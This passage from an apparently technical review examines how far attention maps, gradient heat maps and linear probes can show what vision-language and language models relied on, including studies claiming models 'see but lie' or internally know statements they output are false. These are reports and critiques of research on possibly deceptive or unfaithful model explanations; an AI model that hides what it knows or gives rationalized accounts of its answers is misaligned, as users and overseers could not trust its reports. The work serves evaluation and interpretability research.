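Here $I_{ij}$ is the original pixel, $\tilde{e}_{ij}$ is the processed attention score at that point, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Pixels with a high score keep their brightness, and pixels with a score near zero lose half of it. The model then answers the question again from the altered image.

The test questions involved reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. The percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose in all eight models, by 5.67 points on average:

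| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Source of the attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | The model itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | The model itself |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | The model itself |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | The model itself |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
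| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |

The researchers gave the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models highlights based on another model's attention, because extracting their own took too much memory. These models gained 5.8 points on average, and the four that used their own maps gained 5.5. LLaVA-NeXT 7B improved the most, but because its highlights came from another model's attention, its improvement is not evidence of what it had attended to.

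Even when the map comes from the model itself, using it to highlight part of the image changes the input. If a receipt contains thirty numbers, darkening all but the total makes the total easier to read and leaves no other number to confuse it with. A model that failed to read the total in the original image could succeed with the altered one. Similarly, if the traffic-light model answered "red" after someone darkened everything but the light, it might still have failed to recognise red in the original image.

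The researchers also changed the prompt for the highlighted image, telling the model to "Only use words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region". That instruction alone might help when the score depends on reproducing the exact wording of a document. They also tested asking models to focus on the relevant visual evidence, without any highlighting, and this changed the score by less than one point either way. But that prompt did not include the instruction to use only words from the picture.

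Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with one that deliberately highlights a wrong region, which would have been the most useful control. The closest comparison was a method that highlights whatever the last layer attends to. In Gemma 3 4B, it located the evidence 51.2% of the time on the same measure as before, which is practically chance. Word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones still rose by 5.9 points, compared with 7.3 for their method, but exact matches rose by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.6. Highlighting the right place therefore seems to help, but some of the gain occurs without it.

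A simpler problem is that the prompts told the models no explanation was needed, so this study has no stated reasons to compare with the real ones and can't support a charge of rationalization.

### The shape of attention says little about correctness

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the related belief that a sharply focused attention map means a trustworthy answer. They used three small open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, and summarised each map by two numbers. The first was its entropy, which is low when a few patches get most of the attention and high when the attention is spread out. The second was the number of separate clusters, beyond the first, that the most attended patches formed.

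Across 3,090 questions, the correctness of the answer had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of extra clusters and −0.012 with entropy. Both confidence intervals include zero and stay within 0.05 of it, so even a weak linear relation is unlikely.

The patches the models attended to still mattered to their answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They infer that attention is causally necessary. But masking a patch removes part of the image, so the drop shows only that those patches contained useful information. Comparing this drop with the drop from masking the same number of random patches would show how well attention picked out the important ones.

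These results fit well with those of Liu and colleagues because Liu and colleagues measured where the attention went relative to a human box, while Mann and colleagues measured its shape. A tight focus on the wrong object has the same shape as a tight focus on the right one. And if deep layers attend to the evidence whether the answer is right or wrong, attention to the evidence can't be a good way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

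Their individual cases show how the correlation can be so close to zero. In about 15% of a sample of LLaVA's failures, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one of these, the model was asked whether there was a chair, attended only to a chair, and answered "No". In about 22% of the correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly because the question was one such as "Is this a rainy day?", for which the whole scene is the evidence.

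A more elaborate method, a small neural network trained on labelled examples of LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers, ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 72.5% of the time. Full maps show where attention falls as well as its shape. But nobody looking at a heat map could see the pattern the network used.

Individual maps are easy to overinterpret. In one example, an image showed three baseball players and LLaVA's attention formed three clusters, but the model answered "Four" with 92% probability. Mann and colleagues take this to mean that the model correctly identified three regions and then mistranslated them into a number. However, the count of three came from their clustering procedure, and the map does not show that anything inside the model counted three regions.

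Asking the same question repeatedly was much more informative. In *self-consistency*, the researcher samples several answers, here ten, and records what share of them agree with the most common one. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), reports that this share correlated with correctness at 0.429. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. Self-consistency requires no access to the model's internals, though it takes ten times as much computation. It predicts only whether an answer is right. If the user's remark about the moving cars led the traffic-light model to answer "green" ten times out of ten, its self-consistency would be perfect but would not show that the remark caused the answer.

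### From "seeing" to "lying"

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) accuse models of rationalization, based partly on attention maps. Their benchmark contains 3,000 pairs of images that differ only by one to five edits, such as an object being moved, removed or recoloured. They asked 12 models to count the differences and then identify them.

They describe a phenomenon they call "Seeing but Lying", in which models do well at detecting differences and badly at describing them. The model GLM-4.5V, for instance, scored 92.5% on detection, but only 58.3% of its descriptions matched a real difference. The detection score compares the number of differences that the model reports, $n$, with the true number, $m$:

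$$\text{DS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|n-m|}{m}\right)$$

A model can score high without seeing any particular difference. Given the benchmark's mix of pairs with two to five differences, a model that always answered "three" without looking at the images would score about 70%. The follow-up question also repeats the model's own count, as in "There are two differences in the picture. Can you find them?" This wording would push a model that had guessed the number to supply that many descriptions.

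The description score measures only whether the model's statements are true of the images, so Lv and colleagues can't use it to distinguish a lie or a rationalization from a plain error.

Lv and colleagues use attention maps to try to explain the failures. In one pair of images, the food on a table differed. The map was bright over that food, but the model wrote that the images were identical. They write that the map proves the model "saw" the change, and they call the contradiction "definitive proof" that it ignored valid visual signals. But noticing a change requires comparing two regions. The model may have attended to the food in both images, perhaps because food is the most prominent thing on a table, without computing that it differed.

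Lv and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights only show how information is routed, so they add a second kind of map. For a chosen word, such as "red", they apply the logit lens to the last-layer vector at every image patch and colour the patch by the score for "red". Unlike attention weights, this map shows the content of the vectors, but the model makes no further use of those vectors. In a model of this type, each layer's attention draws on the vectors that entered that layer, so no layer uses the last layer's output at the image patches. Similar information may have been available in earlier layers, but this map can't show whether the model used it.

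Their behavioural results are stronger evidence. For each pair of images, they asked both whether the images were the same and whether they were different. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered "yes" to both questions 37.5% of the time on the hardest pairs, up from 16.5% on the easiest. In those cases the wording of the question must have influenced at least one answer, and an explanation that mentions only the images omits that influence. They also hid parts of the images in four general benchmarks, and the accuracy of the models they tested fell only slightly even with 75% of the image covered. Many of those answers evidently did not depend on the hidden regions, even if an attention map would have highlighted those regions.

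### Heat maps from gradients

Attention maps do not depend on which answer one wants to explain. Gradient-based heat maps do. The best known, Grad-CAM, comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, who designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of image model. Such a network produces a set of *feature maps*, each a grid that records how strongly one visual pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM takes the last set of these, $A^k$, and computes how the score $y^c$ of a chosen answer $c$ responds to small changes in each one. It averages that response over the $Z$ cells of the grid to get a weight for the feature map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

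$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves only the places that count in favour of the answer.

With this method, an accuser could produce one map for "green" and another for "red". A bright upper lamp on the "red" map would mean that features found there raise the score of "red", which is closer to evidence of use than an attention weight is. The "green" map is less helpful. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, the upper lamp would be dark whether the model had ignored it or counted it heavily against "green". The maps are also coarse: in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so two lamps of a traffic light could easily share one.

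To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values along the way. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, picks out details such as the stripes of a tiger cat, which makes it look like a much better explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a map's appearance is a poor guide to whether it explains a network's decision. They reasoned that a map which does so must depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps after each layer. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did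 change, so they passed the test.

Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient times input, which Bastings and Filippova discuss as an alternative to attention in text models. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Where the background is black, the product is zero whatever the network computes, so the shape of the object remains visible.

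In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images and did no better than chance on new ones, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had led to the answer. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A crisp map of the traffic light could likewise show little more than the outlines in the photograph.

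Later work disputes how general the result is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes an objection that the outcome depends on the images used. When researchers repeated the test with images that combined several objects or showed parts of objects, guided backpropagation passed. The test remains in use for newer models, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomizing the weights greatly changed its maps. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way, so the map may still highlight the wrong part of the image.

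### Testing heat maps on chest X-rays

To check whether a map points to the right place, one has to know what the model relied on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to establish this for some answers. They took chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings and asked six models whether each finding was present. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

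- The model answered correctly.
- The answer flipped when an image editor removed the finding from inside the box.
- The answer stayed the same when the editor altered the area outside the box.

For the remaining 1,880 cases, they compared the boxes with the regions that 11 existing methods highlighted. They scored the overlap as the area that the two regions share, divided by the total area that they cover together. The table gives average scores in percent for some of the methods on the three sets of X-rays:

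| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of individual heads | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Covering parts of the image in turn | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Asking the model to point out its evidence | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| MedFocus (the researchers' own method) | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

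The method in the second row scores fairly well only because of how the score is calculated. Its regions covered far too much of the image, so they included practically all of the boxed area every time. The regions the model gave when asked scored worse than most of the heat maps, although a model may be able to identify what it relied on and still be bad at giving coordinates.

An accurate map can have low overlap with a box if the model relies on only one corner of it. The score also depends on the cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted areas. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each method and model, the average score for attention rose from 14.0 to 25.3, still well below MedFocus's 37.9.

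MedFocus covers one anatomical region at a time, such as the heart or the left lung, and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. It needs no attention weights or gradients, and it did better than the methods that use them. However, it barely beat the older method of covering parts of the image in turn on VinDr-CXR, and it may have had an advantage on ImaGenome, which supplied its list of regions.

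Only 2.3% of questions passed all three checks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% for a version of it with medical training. Some of the others may have failed because the editor did a poor job or the model answered wrongly. Still, the low rates are a reason for caution about boxes drawn by people. Liu and colleagues treated the boxed region as the evidence, but a box shows where a person would find the answer, and the model may have relied on something else.

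The benchmark contains only correct answers, because an expert's box can't show what led to a wrong one. We therefore don't know how well any of these maps would explain the traffic-light model's "green". The covering method itself could be more useful there, since it also measures the effect on each word of a longer response. If covering the lower lamp made the words "the lower lamp is lit" much less probable but left "green" as probable as before, that would be evidence for claim 4, that the stated reason did not bring about the answer. The test works here because the answer comes before the explanation. An answer that follows a chain of thought may stay probable because the model can infer it from the text it has already written.

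## What probes can and cannot show

Attention maps and heat maps score places in an input but don't show what the vectors at those places contain. To find out whether the traffic-light model's activations distinguish red from green, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Unlike the logit lens, which can only return tokens, a probe learns from labelled examples how to read activations, so researchers can use it to look for any property that someone can label. Most objections to probes come from this flexibility.

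### How a linear probe works

Suppose the researcher collects 2,000 photographs of traffic lights, half of them red and half green, and labels them 1 and 0. The model processes each photograph with the same question. Each time, the researcher records the activation $h$ from one fixed layer and position, such as layer 20 at the last token of the question. The model itself stays as it is. A linear probe then computes

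$$p(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels of, say, 1,600 of the photographs. If activations had only two numbers, training might arrive at $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. For a photograph with the activation $(2, -1)$, the sum would be $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, and the probe would give red a probability of 0.82.

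The researcher then tests the probe on the 400 photographs it has not seen. Only accuracy on these photographs counts, because a real activation has thousands of numbers, enough for a probe to fit almost any set of 1,600 labels. If the probe gets 94% of the 400 right, and guessing would get 50%, then a probe can decode the colours from that layer.

Many studies report the *AUROC* instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

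*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed how researchers interpret high probe scores. Some took a high score to mean that the model's representations were good quality, and others that the information was easy to extract. Still others thought it showed how the model did its task. Researchers often did not define these terms.

### The probe may have learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Its accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. They proposed comparing the real task with a *control task*, which keeps the same inputs and set of labels but assigns the labels at random.

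Suppose the 2,000 photographs show 100 junctions, with 20 pictures of each. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin for each junction and labels all its pictures "red" or "green" accordingly. Nothing in the model's training could have taught it these labels, so the probe has to recognise the junctions and memorise their labels. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

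$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a linear probe scores 94% on the real colours and 61% on the random ones, its selectivity is 33 points. If a larger probe scores 95% and 91%, its selectivity is only 4 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it does almost as well with meaningless labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how the model represents colour.

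Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to sort words into 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A *hidden layer* lets a probe combine the numbers in an activation in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
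| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points but removed most of the selectivity. It also often led the probe to mislabel the word ending in "s" as a plural name in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe picked up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, and combined them itself.

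Shrinking the probe's hidden layer restored much of the selectivity. Using less training data or penalising large weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably make probes more selective, although it was the most popular way of limiting them at the time.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks give a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests in the same study suggested that it was highly selective. Using random labels may therefore not fully rule out the possibility that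 the activations help the probe.

Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues also argue for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. But the pixels of the photograph contain the colour too, so how easily the colour can be read out matters more to an accuser who says that the model *saw* red. Belinkov describes a measure by Voita and Titov, *minimum description length*, that accounts for both a probe's performance and the complexity needed to achieve it.

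Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Researchers have since adapted the idea to other confounds. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a chain of thought would work when copied into another run. Activations from early positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

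### Information that the task never needed

Even if a probe reads something the model represents, the model may not need it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data in which a property could not help. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One *control dataset* included only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 pairs for training. Since the tense never varied, it could not help a network choose between the three answers.

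They trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of unrestricted pairs, then probed all of them for tense using separate sentences. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one type of network, a BiLSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Unrestricted training (%) | Property held constant (%) |
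|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting from random word vectors reduced accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, holding tense constant in training made little difference to how well a probe could decode it.

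Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random places in half of the strings. Although the *c* was irrelevant to the task, a probe could detect which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

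A vision-language model probably encodes the colour of a traffic light even when the user asks only how many cars are in the picture. Decoding "red" during a question about colour is therefore weak evidence that the model worked out the colour in order to answer. Researchers can test this by changing the question and repeating the probe, which is useful because they can't retrain a large commercial model on control datasets for each property. If the colour is just as decodable when the question is about cars, its presence has little to do with how the model answered.

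### A correlate in place of the target

In street photographs, red lights usually come with standing cars. A probe trained on such photographs may respond to the cars as well as the lamp and still be highly accurate. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that accuracy cannot reveal this. Let $T$ be 1 if the light is red and 0 if it is green, let $N$ be 1 if the cars are standing and 0 if they are moving, and compare two scores:

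$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5N$$

The second score, $s_2$, is at least 1 for a red light and at most 0.5 for a green one. Both scores therefore rank every red light above every green one and have an AUROC of 1. But if someone edits the photograph so that the cars are moving, without changing the lamp, only $s_2$ changes.

Klein tested how much this matters in practice, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each test had a target property and a *nuisance*, another property that might be confused with it. In restaurant reviews, for example, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. Klein trained 70 standard linear probes per test on data in which the target and the nuisance went together 90% of the time, and selected those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

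The next step was to edit the texts so that only the nuisance changed, for instance by rewriting what a review said about the food. Human writers had made the restaurant edits, and a language model made the others. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. The table shows how far these edits moved the scores of equally accurate probes. A shift of 100% equals the average difference in score between the two target classes.

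| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | Writing in the first person | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 3–12% | 2–11% |

Some probes were excellent at detecting a review's opinion of the service, but rewriting only what the review said about the food moved their scores most of the way to the opposite opinion of the service. The same probes responded fully when the opinion of the service changed. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median effect of only 1% to 6%.

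The shift came mainly from the probes' training data. People write in the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but in the training sample first-person writing was correlated with sentiment, so the probes came to depend on it. When Klein trained probes on data without this correlation, the average shift mostly disappeared, though some remained in the restaurant reviews.

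When balanced data is unavailable, Klein recommends choosing probes by how well they rank examples in which the target and the nuisance disagree, such as red lights with moving cars. In the three tests where the usual choice of probe was sensitive to the nuisance, this method reduced the shift by 2 to 15 percentage points and lowered the AUROC by at most 0.012. Removing the nuisance from the activations before training the probe helped further.

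The edits are the weakest part of the study. The judges jointly accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits, and they often disagreed with each other. Removing "not" can also make an opinion sound stronger. A probe that passes for one nuisance may fail for another that nobody tested.

Probes for harmful requests show the same weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Similarly, a probe might output "red" for the disputed photograph because of a brake light on the car in front.

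### Structure in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

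*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which film reviews were run through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple probe could still use the model's activations to predict better than chance whether a review was positive. This is possible because a random network preserves information about its input. Reviews with different words produce different activations, and the probe can learn which activations tend to accompany praise.

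They propose testing every finding against explicit alternatives. For a probe, one alternative is that an untrained network of the same design would give an equally good result. The researcher resets the network's weights at random $B$ times, trains a new probe on each version, and counts how many of them do at least as well as the probe on the trained network. If $k$ of them do, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

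If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none matches.

One set of tests compared a trained BERT network with 100 random versions. Probes for positive reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only in the middle layers.

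A third test concerned an earlier finding that language models represent where places are. The researchers took Pythia-160m, a small language model, kept its learned word vectors and randomised the rest. A linear probe could explain about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the randomised layers. The probe did clearly better on the final layers of the fully trained model, so the trained layers had contributed something beyond the word vectors.

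The information may be present even when the test is failed. Probes can decode parts of speech from the other layers of BERT, and from random networks too. The test separates what the trained network has computed from what came in with the input. If a probe could find "red" equally well in an untrained vision-language model, claim 1 (that the information was inside the model) would still be true, but only in the sense that it is true of the image file. An accuser who says the model "saw" the red light means more than that the information was in the input.

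Comparing accuracies alone can also hide a real difference. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer, hardly better than the 96.3% reached on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. But Hewitt and Liang found a selectivity of 31.4 for that layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network apparently relied more on recognising individual words.

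*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives such as shuffling the labels, resetting only one part of the network, or using a partly trained version. Each rules out a different explanation, so researchers should report which they tried.

### When a probe fails

A probe that finds nothing can also mislead. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who probes the same language model for information about gender on three sets of text. The AUROC is 1 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on more realistic text, in which about seven sentences in ten contain no clue. On a hundred sentences with even fewer clues, it is 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

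Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the texts contains a clue, that the probe reads every clue perfectly, and that texts without one get a score in the middle. If the researcher picks one text from each class, the probe ranks them correctly when at least one contains a clue, and otherwise has an even chance. Hai and Li's general formula then reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2$$

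For $\alpha = 0.3$, this gives $0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755$, so even a perfect probe can't exceed this. In a small sample, there is also a threshold for the share of texts with clues, below which no test can tell the probe's output from chance. Halving that threshold takes four times as many texts. Hai and Li say that an auditor who falls below it should report that the test was "underpowered", not that the model is "unbiased".

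Whether a probe finds information depends partly on how the model represents it. Suppose two numbers in the activation have the same sign when the light is red and opposite signs when it is green. No weighted sum of these numbers separates the colours, but a probe with a hidden layer can. Keeping a probe simple makes it less likely to learn the task itself, but more likely to miss something the model represents. A probe can also fail because the researcher looked at the wrong layer or position.

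Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure to find information can be more meaningful than its success. That is true in principle, because a model can't use information it doesn't have. But the researcher first has to show that the probe would have found the information if it had been there, for example by testing the probe on clear photographs whose colour the model reliably names. This check is especially important before calling an explanation a confabulation, which requires that the true account be missing from the model.

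### What a probe result must report

Barez and colleagues list reporting standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes, results for every layer, and stability across repeated runs. Together with the experiments above, they suggest what an accuser should report before using a probe to support claim 1:

- The layer and position of the activations, and how many others the researcher tried.
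- Accuracy on held-out examples beside the score for guessing, with the number of examples and the variation between runs.
- The type of probe and its selectivity on a suitable control task.
- The accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network, if the claim is that the model worked the information out.
- Results on examples where the target and its likely correlates disagree.
- Results on examples that the model answered wrongly, including the disputed one. A probe that works on clear photographs may fail on the blurred one that led to "green".

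Even a probe that meets all these conditions does not support claim 2, that something the explanation leaves out brought about the answer. Belinkov attributes this gap to the fact that researchers train probes separately, after the model is finished, and score them without using the model's own answers. If two models are identical up to layer 20, a probe at that layer has the same accuracy on both, even if only one model's later layers use the colour. Even 100% accuracy would therefore not show whether a model uses the colour.

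Probing for the suspected cause itself doesn't show whether it affected the answer. The user's remark about the moving cars is part of the prompt, so a good probe could almost certainly distinguish conversations that contain it from those that don't, even if the remark had never changed an answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports errors in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe on the last layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these errors, compared with about 2% expected from guessing. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that the value was "present but not used". The probe result supports the claim that the value was present, but not that it was unused, because it might have influenced the output and been outweighed by another candidate. To test whether the model used the value, a researcher has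 to change the activations and see what happens to the answer, as in *amnesic probing*, which removes the decoded information.

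## Probes for knowledge a model does not report

Some researchers train probes on a model's activations to detect whether a statement is true. If a model states something false and a probe classifies the statement as false, the model may have known it was false. Researchers have drawn versions of this conclusion since 2022, and three papers from September 2026 test it more carefully. One of them found most of the supposedly hidden knowledge in the model's own output probabilities.

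### Early claims and an objection

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small network, or probe, to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. They used about 6,000 sentences, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and always tested the probe on a topic excluded from its training data. Its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly whether the sentences were true worked little better than guessing, even after a correction for its bias toward "true". On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, the probe reached at most 64% accuracy, or 71% with a new classification threshold.

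Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", but they give reasons other than lying why a model might write a sentence that it can afterwards classify as false. The model commits to each word before choosing the next, and a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest" is hard to finish truthfully. A false ending can also be the most probable one if the rest of the probability is split among many true endings. Models also often pick words partly at random.

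Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one "no", and trained a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. But when the researchers shifted the threshold between the two answers so that each model gave both equally often, the models' own accuracy rose to 67.2%, which closed about half of the gap without using internal states.

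The best evidence in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" for a difference between knowledge and output comes from one model, UnifiedQA. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes work best on activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. In some cases, including questions that the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. But the model computes the activation at "Hartford" only after writing the word, so that activation can't have influenced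 the choice. The probe may therefore be detecting that the model recognises a good answer after writing it, which is different from knowing the answer and withholding it. Orgad and colleagues also report that a probe trained on one task rarely beat the model's output probabilities on another.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the two earlier methods on LLaMA 30B. A probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type scored 83% on scientific facts but only 41% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53%. Probes of Burns and colleagues' type satisfied the formula almost perfectly, usually by detecting which sentences contained a negation, but their accuracy was 50% to 57%.

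Their deeper objection is that the formula can't distinguish truth from many other properties. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1. Labels don't solve the problem, because people can only label sentences whose truth is already fairly clear, and most of those are also commonly believed.

Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly might not track belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is systematically wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own view. Following the philosopher Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann propose that an activation pattern represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses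 the pattern for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. They think language models may well have beliefs in this sense, but that a probe's accuracy bears only on the first condition.

### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions followed. The others differed from a valid conclusion by a single change, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

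A linear probe on layer 18 nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on logical structures it had not seen in training. By the standards of the earlier work, this looks like a model that knows which conclusions are invalid and won't say so. Villuri and colleagues then checked the model's output scores. They computed the margin

$$m = \text{logit(YES)} - \text{logit(NO)}$$

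for every problem. The model answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero. With no probe and no training, the margin alone ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

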